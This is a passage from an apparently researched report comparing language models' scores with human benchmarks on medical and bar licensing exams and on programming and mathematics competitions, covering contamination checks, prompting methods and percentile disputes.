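The search checked only the text of the questions, so a question counted as contaminated if all or part of its wording appeared in the training text, even without an answer or outside an exam. OpenAI took its AP essay questions from the 2022 exams, while GPT-4's pretraining text mostly ends in September 2021. The search still matched all six essay questions in the two English exams, most likely because they quote older passages or repeat standard instructions. The figure of 92% for English Literature therefore probably overstates how much of the exam GPT-4 had seen.

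The search can also miss an exam question that appears in the training data with its names and numbers changed, since the strings may no longer match. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, from the newsletter AI Snake Oil, raised this objection and recommended comparing texts by similarity of meaning instead. It also reported direct evidence that GPT-4 had memorized some test material. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. In the newsletter's own trials, the model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September, which matches the date when most of its training data ends.

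OpenAI had used recent contests, so memorization did not inflate the Codeforces rating. But the example shows how much memorization can raise a score, and most of the other exams can't be split by date this way. OpenAI's contamination figures also cover only GPT-4, so there is no published check of this kind for GPT-3.5's top scores in psychology, art history and environmental science.

Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 for memorization without access to its training data. They gave it part of a question and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. It reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension benchmark, almost word for word 17% of the time. On paywalled official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, no continuation overlapped with the original by even 50%. A match is strong evidence of memorization, but the lack of one doesn't prove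 that the question wasn't in the training data.

Reworded copies of exam questions may therefore have raised individual scores. But they could explain the ranking only if they helped a great deal on the bar exam and very little in English Literature. OpenAI's search found no matches for the bar exam, and AI Snake Oil infers that Casetext and CodeX used a new exam paper. In English Literature, the search matched almost every question.

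## Medical and legal licensing exams

OpenAI's March 2023 table includes the bar exam but no medical licensing exam, so the evidence for medicine comes from other researchers. Licensing exams have official pass marks, so it is easier to tell when models reached human level on them than on most tests. Medicine and law both produce enormous amounts of text, and multiple-choice questions make up all or half of each exam that researchers have tested models on.

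### GPT-3.5 near the medical pass mark

Doctors in the United States must pass the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Medical students take Step 1, on basic science, and Step 2, on diagnosis and patient management. Doctors take Step 3 after their first months of practice. The pass mark varies by year but is about 60% of questions answered correctly.

In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on about 350 official sample questions from June 2022, leaving out those with images. They asked each question in three ways: as ordinary multiple choice, as multiple choice with a request to justify every option, and with no options. Physicians graded the answers and classed some as indeterminate. The main figures below count those answers as wrong, and the figures in parentheses exclude them.

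| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 36.1% (55.8%) | 56.9% (59.1%) | 55.7% (61.3%) |
| Multiple choice with justification | 41.2% (64.5%) | 49.5% (52.4%) | 59.8% (65.2%) |
| No options | 45.4% (75.0%) | 54.1% (61.5%) | 61.5% (68.8%) |

Kung and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT performed at or near the passing threshold. Others have since written that it passed, but that claim depends on excluding its indeterminate answers. If those answers receive no credit, as they would for a human candidate, ChatGPT reached 60% in only one of the nine combinations.

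Nori and colleagues got similar results with official material in March 2023. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 58.8% on the same sample exam, this time including the questions with images, and 53.6% on a larger set of 2,173 official self-assessment questions. GPT-4 got 86.7% on both. It could not see the images, but it correctly answered 70% to 80% of the questions that referred to one, often by working from the written case history. GPT-3.5 therefore came close to the pass mark without reliably reaching it, and GPT-4 exceeded it by more than 25 points.

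Both studies tested only multiple-choice questions, so they left out the 13 computer simulations in Step 3, in which the candidate manages a patient.

### Specialised and general models

Most later studies use MedQA, a collection of USMLE-style questions from unofficial sources. Its test set has 1,273 four-option questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compares MedQA scores with a pass mark of 60% and an expert level of 87%. The expert level matches the accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for a candidate at the 95th percentile of the licensing exam.

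| Model | Date | MedQA | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 53.6% | Five solved examples |
| Codex | 2022 | 60.2% | Vote among 100 answers |
| Med-PaLM | 2022 | 67.2% | Medical tuning, vote |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 81.4% | Five solved examples |
| GPT-4, base model | March 2023 | 86.1% | Five solved examples |
| Med-PaLM 2, best variant | May 2023 | 86.5% | Fine-tuned on MedQA questions |
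| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 90.2% | Medprompt |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 84.4% | Question only |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 96.0% | Question only |

Codex, a relative of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI built for programming, beat the pass mark on MedQA by only two or three questions. Google's Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters, passed more clearly, with 67.6%, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023). Google then tuned Flan-PaLM for medicine to make Med-PaLM. Physicians rated Med-PaLM's long answers much higher than Flan-PaLM's, but its MedQA score, 67.2%, was no better.

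Google got higher scores with Med-PaLM 2, which it made by fine-tuning a stronger general model, PaLM 2, on the training portions of several medical datasets, including 10,178 MedQA questions. For each test question, the model wrote 11 explanations with answers, then read them all and produced 33 revised answers. The most common revised answer was used as the final one. With this method it scored 85.4%. A separate variant fine-tuned only on MedQA questions had the best result, 86.5%. Two months earlier, the base version of GPT-4 had reached 86.1% with no medical fine-tuning and five solved examples, about five fewer correct answers than the best variant.

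The next advance also came from a general model, GPT-4 Turbo, which became the first in this series to pass 87% when used with Medprompt, a prompting procedure from Microsoft. Medprompt looks up similar solved questions, has the model write explanations for them, and takes a vote over several runs with the options in a different order each time. GPT-4o was still below 87% when it received only the question, so whether models reached expert level in medicine in 2023 or 2024 depends on whether such elaborate prompting counts.

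Specialised training has had more effect on small models. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 92.0% on MedQA in September 2026, more than Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which have 15 to 25 times as many parameters. But Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model a third of MedGemma's size, scored 91.9%. The specialised models also depended more on the answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from three sets of medical questions, twelve models lost 31 points on average, and the two MedGemma models lost the most, 38 and 40 points. There is no evidence in this record that the early medical scores came from special medical training, since general models reached each level at about the same time or sooner.

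### From o1 to the latest scores

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, scored 96.0% on MedQA without any examples or special prompting, almost 12 points above GPT-4o. MedQA had been public for years, so memorized questions could have contributed to the score. To check, the researchers tested both models on the Japanese national medical exam of February 2024, which took place after o1's training data cut-off. They used only the 275 questions that had five options, a single right answer and no images. GPT-4o scored 92.7% and o1-preview 98.2% on these questions in Japanese. The exam's pass mark is around 80%.

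The gain in points was smaller there, but o1-preview made about 75% fewer mistakes than GPT-4o on both exams. This is good evidence that the improvement on MedQA was real.

The gains were much smaller on the official USMLE practice papers. Scores rose by at most five points on any of the six papers and did not rise on the Step 3 self-assessment, where both models scored about 81%. Missing images probably explain part of this, because 13% to 14% of the official questions refer to an image.

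Top MedQA scores have hardly risen since o1-preview. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 15 configurations of general language models in October 2026. The best scored 96.9%, making about 40 mistakes, compared with about 51 for o1-preview two years earlier. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that may depend on a missing image, so the remaining mistakes may be a poor measure of medical knowledge.

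Results on other medical questions are less clear. On MedMCQA, a set of mostly single-fact questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams, Nananukul and Kejriwal put the expert level at 90%. The best of the fourteen models they tested scored 83.8%, no better than the 83.9% o1-preview scored in 2024 on a larger sample of the same questions. They didn't test any Claude or Gemini models, so a stronger model may have reached 90%. Still, the claim that models have reached the expert level in medicine is based largely on questions in the style of one country's exam.

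Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for memorization by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 27% of questions. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, but most of each model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct. Some questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct, so the 7.4-point difference may overstate the benefit of memorization.

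### Exams in Poland, Germany and Spain

GPT-3.5 came close to passing in the United States, but it passed none of 297 Polish specialist exams, which suggests that medicine as a whole was not an early success. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) reports results on the multiple-choice papers that Polish doctors and dentists take at the end of their specialist training. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 184 of them (62%), and the January 2024 version passed 222 (75%).

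Results varied widely between specialties. The two versions of GPT-4 scored between 69% and 82% on exams in lung disease, but neither scored above 55% on the 2018 and 2019 exams in children's dentistry. Models therefore reached the pass mark in some medical specialties later than on the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed in March 2023.

The Polish exams differ from the USMLE in both language and level, and either could explain GPT-3.5's failure. German results help separate the two. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* reports that GPT-3.5 averaged 58% across three sittings of the German licensing exam, which tests general medical knowledge and has a pass mark of 60%. It passed one of the three. GPT-3.5 was about as close to the pass mark in the United States, so a foreign language alone need not have lowered its score much. The specialist level of the Polish exams was probably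 the larger obstacle, although Polish text is also likely to be scarcer than German in the training data.

The German study also compares the models with ordinary candidates, which most of the American studies do not. Students answered 76% of the questions correctly on average. GPT-4 answered 85% correctly, and GPT-3.5 scored well below the student average.

More recent models have taken exams that were new to them. In January 2026, Spain held its annual entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. García-Hidalgo (2026) gave 839 of the questions to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in 12 configurations that varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning. The best configuration got 94.8% right across the four exams.

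Models still did worse on questions with images. Their odds of answering these correctly were a third of their odds on other questions when they received the images, and about a ninth when they did not. A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would get about 86% of the image questions right with the images and 68% without them.

How hard a question was for people only loosely predicted how hard it was for the models. García-Hidalgo ranked the questions by how many candidates answered them correctly, and again by how many of the 12 model configurations did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40. It could not have been perfect, because all 12 configurations answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, and those can't be ranked against each other. But the correlation was 0.63 when García-Hidalgo simulated models for which the same questions are hard as for people,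 but which are better at all of them. So a model can score as well as a strong candidate while making quite different mistakes, and an exam's difficulty for people is a poor guide to when models will pass it.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the bar exam

Half of the Uniform Bar Exam is the Multistate Bar Examination, which has 200 multiple-choice questions. Most describe an invented situation and ask how the law applies to it. The other half consists of essays and practical tasks based on documents that candidates receive in the exam.

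In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* tested GPT-3.5 on an official practice paper for the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, running the model 107 times with different prompts and settings. The best combination got 50.3% right, compared with an average of 68% for students and the roughly 58% to 62% needed to pass. GPT-3.5 reached a passing score in only two of the seven areas of law, Evidence and Torts.

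The most successful prompt asked GPT-3.5 to rank its top three answers. The right answer was among its first two choices 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded from this that a language model would probably pass the multiple-choice half soon. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 200 practice questions with explanations, but its scores fell.

GPT-4 passed the bar exam three months later. It scored 298 points out of 400, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the written half. The testers' paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gives GPT-4 297 points and ChatGPT 213. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4's score was high enough for all of them, while ChatGPT's was 47 points below the lowest.

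### The dispute over the 90th percentile

By the end of May 2023, Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) had reported that Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, was challenging OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure. He mainly questioned which people the score of 298 was being compared with, rather than the score itself.

OpenAI cited no source for the percentile. In their draft paper, the testers mentioned only an online chart from a recent exam. The number fits the Illinois chart for February, when most candidates are retaking the exam, but not the July chart, which puts GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile.

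July candidates also include people who are retaking the exam, about 23% of the total. To remove them, Martínez had to estimate the distribution of first-time scores, because the exam's organisers don't publish it. He assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Official data put the first-time average on the multiple-choice half at 143.8. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled the figure to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He then worked out the spread from the pass rate and pass mark in New York. If x is the pass mark, μ the average, and z the number of standard deviations from the average at which the observed share of candidates fails, the standard deviation is

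σ = (x − μ) / z.

On this curve, GPT-4's 298 is only about ten points above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

For the last comparison, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. His other figures can be used to check the result. GPT-4's 62nd percentile among first-time candidates implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, which puts about 30% of those candidates below 270. Another 32% score between 270 and GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 outscores 32 of every 70 who pass, or about 46%. This supports the 45th percentile in the paper's results section over the 48th in its abstract.

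The two halves of the exam give very different results. The table shows GPT-4's approximate percentile in each group.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored clearly above the typical candidate in multiple choice but slightly below in writing. Compared with only the candidates who went on to qualify as lawyers, its writing ranked near the bottom. This weakness in writing makes the bar exam less of an exception in OpenAI's table, where GPT-4 also ranked low on two English exams with essays.

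When Martínez reran the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost the same as the original testers' 75.7%. He had more doubts about the written score. Official graders use detailed point sheets, train for the task, and first mark a shared set of 30 essays so that they grade consistently. GPT-4's graders were lawyers on the research team who knew which essays came from GPT-4. They compared its answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, and nobody knows what marks those answers received. EDRM's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025) adds that the team split the essay questions into parts before giving them to the model. Martínez calculated that if the written score were nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would fall to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates.

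The testers had anticipated some of these objections. They acknowledged that this kind of grading varies, but argued that using several reviewers made a grading error large enough to change the result unlikely. Independent lawyers who graded blinded samples gave marks at least as high as the testers' own. The testers also pointed out that the multiple-choice score left a wide margin. GPT-4 scored 158 points on that half, so it needed only 112 from the written half to reach 270, and it received 140.

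Martínez agrees that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but the answer supports only the pass, not the 90th-percentile claim. For this report's timeline, GPT-4 reached the pass mark on the whole exam and the median on the multiple-choice half. Its score on the written half was at or just below the median.

### Law since GPT-4

The longest series of scores in law comes from the LSAT, the law school admission test. GPT-3.5 scored in the 40th percentile and GPT-4 in the 88th. In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, estimated from past score distributions that o1 scored in the 98th or 99th percentile. The estimate is plausible because o1 answered nearly all the questions correctly. But the LSAT tests reading and reasoning and requires no knowledge of law.

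Results on bar exams have become scarcer and less independent. Descrybe, which sells legal AI, gave 200 multistate bar questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It assessed both their answers and their reasoning and reported that its own product did better, according to LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026). Another company, Lizzy AI, reports in *AI Platforms Pass the Israeli Bar Exams with Flying Colors* that ChatGPT and two specialised legal tools each scored over 90% on Israel's June 2026 bar exam.

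The American series will also be hard to continue. Some US candidates now take a new bar exam scored from 500 to 750, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing these scores with those on the old 400-point scale.

Better evidence on legal writing comes from the University of Maryland's law school, where professors graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students in 2025. Its grades ranged from A+ to B. A year later the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and saw no noticeable improvement, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. This suggests reasoning models were competitive with law students on written exams by 2025, though students at one school are a different population from bar candidates.

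The most direct comparison of multiple-choice and written law exams is from India. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) collected 6,218 multiple-choice questions from four public exams, two for admission to law degrees and two for recruiting judges in Delhi. Their human baseline was the average score of each year's top candidate, which is much higher than a pass mark or a median.

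| Exam | Top candidates | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 Chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate admission | 148.9 | 100.6 | 134.7 | 156.6 |
| Postgraduate admission | 88.6 | 63.7 | 100.8 | 102.8 |
| Delhi judges | 162.7 | 85.9 | 162.7 | 182.5 |
| Delhi senior judges | 114.1 | 62.5 | 119.4 | 139.4 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top candidates on all four. The papers and answer keys were public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

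To test long written answers, Juvekar and colleagues used the exam that lawyers must pass to file cases in India's Supreme Court. They had three models answer the same papers as the top candidate of 2023. Five lawyers with the qualification graded the scripts without knowing which were human. All five gave the human script a higher total than any model's. Gemini came closest, averaging 203 marks over three papers against the candidate's 228.

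Gemini's results differed by paper. On professional ethics, three of the five graders preferred its script. On leading cases, Juvekar and colleagues describe a statistical tie, but their marks don't support this. Four graders put the human script 12 to 18 marks ahead, and the fifth scored the two equal. Graders complained of missing precedents, digressions and an unsuitable style. A fourth paper, on drafting court documents, was left out of the comparison after an examiner judged Gemini's trial attempt impossible to mark because it broke the required format.

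The comparison uses only one human script, and graders disagreed about it, giving the same answers on court procedure anywhere from 69 to 98 marks. The models scored below the year's best candidate, but they may have scored above the median. Still, the same model that outscored top candidates on every multiple-choice exam scored below one on the written exam, in the same country and profession.

### Which profession came first

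| Bar | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Flan-PaLM in 2022 on MedQA; GPT-4 on official questions | GPT-4 |
| Typical candidate | GPT-4 | GPT-4 overall, but not clearly in writing |
| Top 5% or so, multiple choice | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt; o1-preview without it | GPT-4 with a tailored prompt |

Language models reached the pass mark in medicine before law, but probably by less than a year. This order depends on Flan-PaLM, which outsiders could not use and so could not test on the bar exam. OpenAI's models went from failing to passing in both fields between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the order in which they passed is formally unknown. It is clearer that GPT-3.5 was closer to passing in medicine. On multiple-choice questions with similar passing rates, it scored 54% to 59% in medicine with a simple prompt, and 50% in law with the best of many prompts. Its lead in medicine applies only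 to general licensing exams, since it failed every Polish specialist exam.

GPT-4 was the first tested model to reach the level of the typical candidate in each profession, so the results don't show whether models reached that level first in medicine or law. The medical comparison is with German students, and the legal one is with American candidates.

Whether the models reach the highest threshold, the 95th percentile, depends on the prompt. When Martínez added solved examples and instructions, GPT-4's multiple-choice score in law rose to the 95th percentile of July candidates. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same percentile for their expert level in medicine, and GPT-4 Turbo needed comparable prompting to reach that level on MedQA. The scores are too close, and the methods too different, to show whether models reached this level first in law or in medicine.

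The medical results include nothing comparable to the written half of the bar exam. Judged only on multiple-choice questions, models would appear to have reached each score threshold in law nearly as early as in medicine. Much of medicine's apparent lead may therefore come from differences in how the two professions test candidates.

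## Competitive programming and competition mathematics

Language models lagged in programming and mathematics contests in 2023 but now lead in them. In March 2023, GPT-4 passed the bar exam but ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces and scored no better than random guessing on the AMC 10. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were beating the world's best contest programmers and getting full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

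### What a contest problem demands

In a typical programming contest, participants have about three hours to write programs for five to ten problems. A server runs each program on hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all, but not always why it failed. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) divides the work into three steps: understanding a long description, finding an algorithm that is fast enough, and writing it without errors.

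One of their examples is Backspace, a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty. It gives two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right, but may press backspace instead of typing any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether the result can be t. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb".

With five letters, a program could try all 32 combinations of letters and backspaces, but the strings can have 100,000 letters and the program has two seconds. The solution is to work from the end. If the last letters of s and t match, the program crosses both off. If they don't, the typist must have pressed backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, which deleted the letter before it, so the program crosses the last two letters off s. If t runs out first, the answer is yes.

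The solution to a competition problem takes no specialist knowledge, but the problem statement contains no hint of it. The medical and bar exams, by contrast, mostly require knowledge of the material.

### Codeforces ratings from GPT-3.5 to o3

OpenAI estimated its models' Codeforces ratings from simulated contests rather than live ones. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes the method used from GPT-4o onwards. OpenAI took 12 contests held after the models' training data ended and let each model submit up to ten programs per problem. It worked out where the model's score would have placed it in each contest, then chose the rating that made those placings most likely.

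| Model | Presented | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 260 | Below 5th |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 | Below 5th |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra contest training | September 2024 | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, with a selection procedure | September 2024 | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8th |

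General-purpose models passed the median contestant in the four months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o and o1-preview. Under the rating formula, o1-preview's 450-point lead gives it odds of about 13 to one of finishing ahead of GPT-4o. o3's 1,051-point lead over o1 gives it odds of more than 400 to one. OpenAI trained the o1 models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* explains. This training may have caused the jump from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

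OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the 200 best active contestants, although the very best people still solved more problems. That estimate depends partly on making many attempts. OpenAI generated 1,162 programs for each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose which to submit. On one problem only 12 of the 1,162 were correct, and o3 solved it on the ninth submission. Contestants earn more for solving a problem quickly, and o3's rating would have been higher if OpenAI had used its actual speed. Instead, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with as many failed attempts.

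As on the Spanish medical exams, a problem's difficulty for people only loosely predicted its difficulty for the model. o3 failed a problem with a difficulty rating of 2000, for which only one of its programs was correct, yet it wrote 143 correct programs for a problem rated 3400.

The improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview was much smaller in everyday software work than in competitive programming. On Codeforces, GPT-4o scored in the 11th percentile and o1-preview in the 62nd. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, o1-preview's solve rate was about 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. The gain from o1 to o3 on SWE-bench Verified was larger, at about 23 points.

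### How far behind GPT-4 really was

The rating of 392 understates GPT-4's ability because OpenAI used a harsher method in 2023. It simulated each of ten recent contests 100 times. After each simulation, it adjusted the rating repeatedly, as if the model kept getting the same result, until the rating settled. About half of the simulations ended at zero because a model solved no problems, and the published rating is an average that includes those zeros. If half of GPT-4's own simulations ended at zero, the others averaged about 780. GPT-4's highest rating from a single contest was about 1300, compared with 1000 for GPT-3.5.

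GPT-4 was well below the median contestant however one treats the zeros. Even a rating of 780 would be below GPT-4o's 808, which was only at the 11th percentile.

GPT-4 did much better on simple programs. On HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions, OpenAI reported 67.0% for GPT-4 and 48.1% for GPT-3.5. On Leetcode's practice problems, GPT-4 solved 76% of the easy ones, 26% of the medium ones and 7% of the hard ones. Outside tests found a similar limit. In *Evaluating GPT's Programming Capability through CodeWars' Katas* (2023), GPT-4 solved one of six problems from the two hardest levels of another practice site. It solved that problem on the first try, and the researchers suspected that it had seen the problem in training.

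*Unmasking the giant* (2023) compares the models with people on Leetcode problems. GPT-4 clearly outscored people on the paper's train set but scored below them on its test set, which measures how well a model generalizes. This fits AI Snake Oil's finding that GPT-4 solved old Codeforces problems and failed new ones. The human figure is rough because Leetcode publishes only the share of submitted solutions that are correct, so someone who fails twice and then succeeds counts as one correct solution in three.

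A university exam gives a better human comparison. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), GPT-4 matched the average student, with 24 of 40 points on an algorithms exam that covered much of the theory contestants use. GPT-3.5 got 20.5. The graders knew which answers came from GPT-4, so its score is less reliable than one from blind grading. In the same month, OpenAI put GPT-4 in the bottom 5% of contestants. The early lag was on hard new problems rather than in programming as a subject.

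### AlphaCode's head start

A specialised system had come close to the middle of the contest field well before GPT-4. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode reached an estimated rating of 1238, only 20 points below o1-preview's rating two and a half years later. But AlphaCode reached this rating by choosing from up to a million candidate programs per problem. It discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement and grouped the rest by how they behaved, to avoid wasting submissions on near-copies.

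AlphaCode shows what the training of general-purpose models lacked, though it does not change the date for those models. DeepMind pretrained it on 715 gigabytes of public code. Li and colleagues found that models with only this pretraining could write good code and solve simple problems but very few contest problems, and that further training on past contests was critical.

AlphaCode's results also show that "the median contestant" can mean the median of everyone who competed recently or the median of those in a typical contest. Its rating was higher than those of 72% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months, but it finished slightly below the middle on average in the contests themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger contestants take part more often. In a typical contest, o1-preview would have been near the middle, and o1 would have been the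 first general-purpose model clearly above it. Both date from September 2024, so using this definition barely changes the date when models passed the median contestant.

### The informatics olympiads

The International Olympiad in Informatics draws its contestants from national teams, so its median is much harder to reach than the Codeforces median. Contestants have ten hours for six problems, each worth 100 points. The organisers divide every problem into subtasks and count a contestant's best result on each subtask. Contestants can make at most 50 submissions per problem.

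OpenAI entered its contest-trained version of o1 in 2024 under these rules. For each subtask, the system generated 10,000 programs. It wrote its own test inputs, ran the programs on 256 of them, and grouped programs with identical outputs. It then ranked the groups, partly by a learned score and partly by how their programs did on the public tests, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

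The system scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile. OpenAI calculated that 50 random submissions per problem would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So the system had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but its selection procedure did not reliably identify them, and recovered 57 of the 206 points that random choice would have lost.

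Against the weaker field on Codeforces, the same system, with a similar selection procedure, was at the 98th percentile.

A later version of o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions each, enough for gold. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate, without splitting the problems into subtasks or building an elaborate selection procedure. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work. It often wrote a slow but simple program and compared the results with those of its faster one.

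In 2025, OpenAI entered a group of general reasoning models that it had not trained specifically for the olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports that the group finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, under the same time and submission limits. This put OpenAI in the top 2%, up from the middle of the field in 2024.

Xu Qiwen of China had the best human score at the 2026 informatics olympiad, 498.27 out of 600, in a field of nearly 400, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). A specialised system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* describes it as the first AI system known to have outscored the best human contestant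 on an olympiad problem set.

The Nemotron team's results on the 2025 problems show that a small model can still gain a lot from specialisation. The team's smaller model scored 130 points before contest training and 291 after it. Repeatedly generating, evaluating and refining solutions raised its score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

The strongest general-purpose models no longer need such help. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models, covers three years of olympiad problems. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all of them. The models worked in an ordinary coding tool without internet access. Unlike human contestants, they could not submit a program to see its score, so they had to decide when it was finished. The models did not compete live, but the 2026 problems came out only after the companies had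 trained them.

### University and professional contests

In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best university team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5, which was already public, found correct answers to 11 problems. An experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the hardest problem itself, after nine submissions. Willison (2025) adds that OpenAI's models could run their code but had no internet access. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, which would have put it second.

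OpenAI's system faced the strongest human field so far at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, which bring some of the world's best contest programmers to Japan. In an exhibition match that OpenAI sponsored, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up, a human finalist, scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let the model use more computation.

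The system solved three problems quickly but failed repeatedly on the other two, and took about three hours to solve the first of those. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system could not have solved most of the set six months earlier. General-purpose models went from the 11th percentile on Codeforces to beating every finalist in a little over two years.

### Mathematics from the AMC to the AIME

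In mathematics too, GPT-4 could do routine problems in 2023 but not contest ones. It solved 92.0% of GSM-8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's pretraining text included part of the GSM-8K training set, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

On the American Mathematics Competitions, GPT-4 got five of 25 questions right on the AMC 10, the number expected from guessing, and ten of 25 on the AMC 12. Without images it got six and eight, and the base model got seven and five. Only the AMC 12 score of ten is clearly better than guessing, and OpenAI estimated its percentile from the previous year's score distributions. GPT-4 may have been near the median on the AMC 12 while showing no clear ability on the AMC 10, but a few lucky answers could account for much of the difference.

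Students who do well on these papers can sit the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is almost useless. OpenAI's results for the 2024 papers were:

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The text of OpenAI's announcement gives 12% for GPT-4o rather than 9.3%, but the increase to o1 is large either way. When OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per question and used a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%, or 13.9 questions out of 15. The claim that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States is based on that 13.9, although students get only one attempt and o1 averaged 11.1 with one answer per question.

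An independent test suggests that the improvement extended beyond contests. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave o1-preview 105 original high-school- and college-level problems, and it got 90 right. In 2023, GPT-4 with a tool for running code had got 53 completely right. Davis tried only three problems from one group of 12 similar ones and assumed that the model would solve the others in the same way. The problems had been online for a year, but he doubted that this mattered much.

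Most of o1-preview's mistakes involved spatial reasoning. In one set of questions, an astronaut on the far side of the Moon looks towards the Earth or the Sun during an eclipse. The model gave the same answers as for an astronaut on the near side, failing to account for the Moon blocking the view of the Earth. Davis judged the model comparable on these problems to a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and Wikipedia.

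### The mathematics olympiad and beyond

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write full proofs for six problems, worth up to 42 points in total. Luong and Lockhart (2025) note in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that only about 8% of contestants, who are already the six best students from each country, receive gold.

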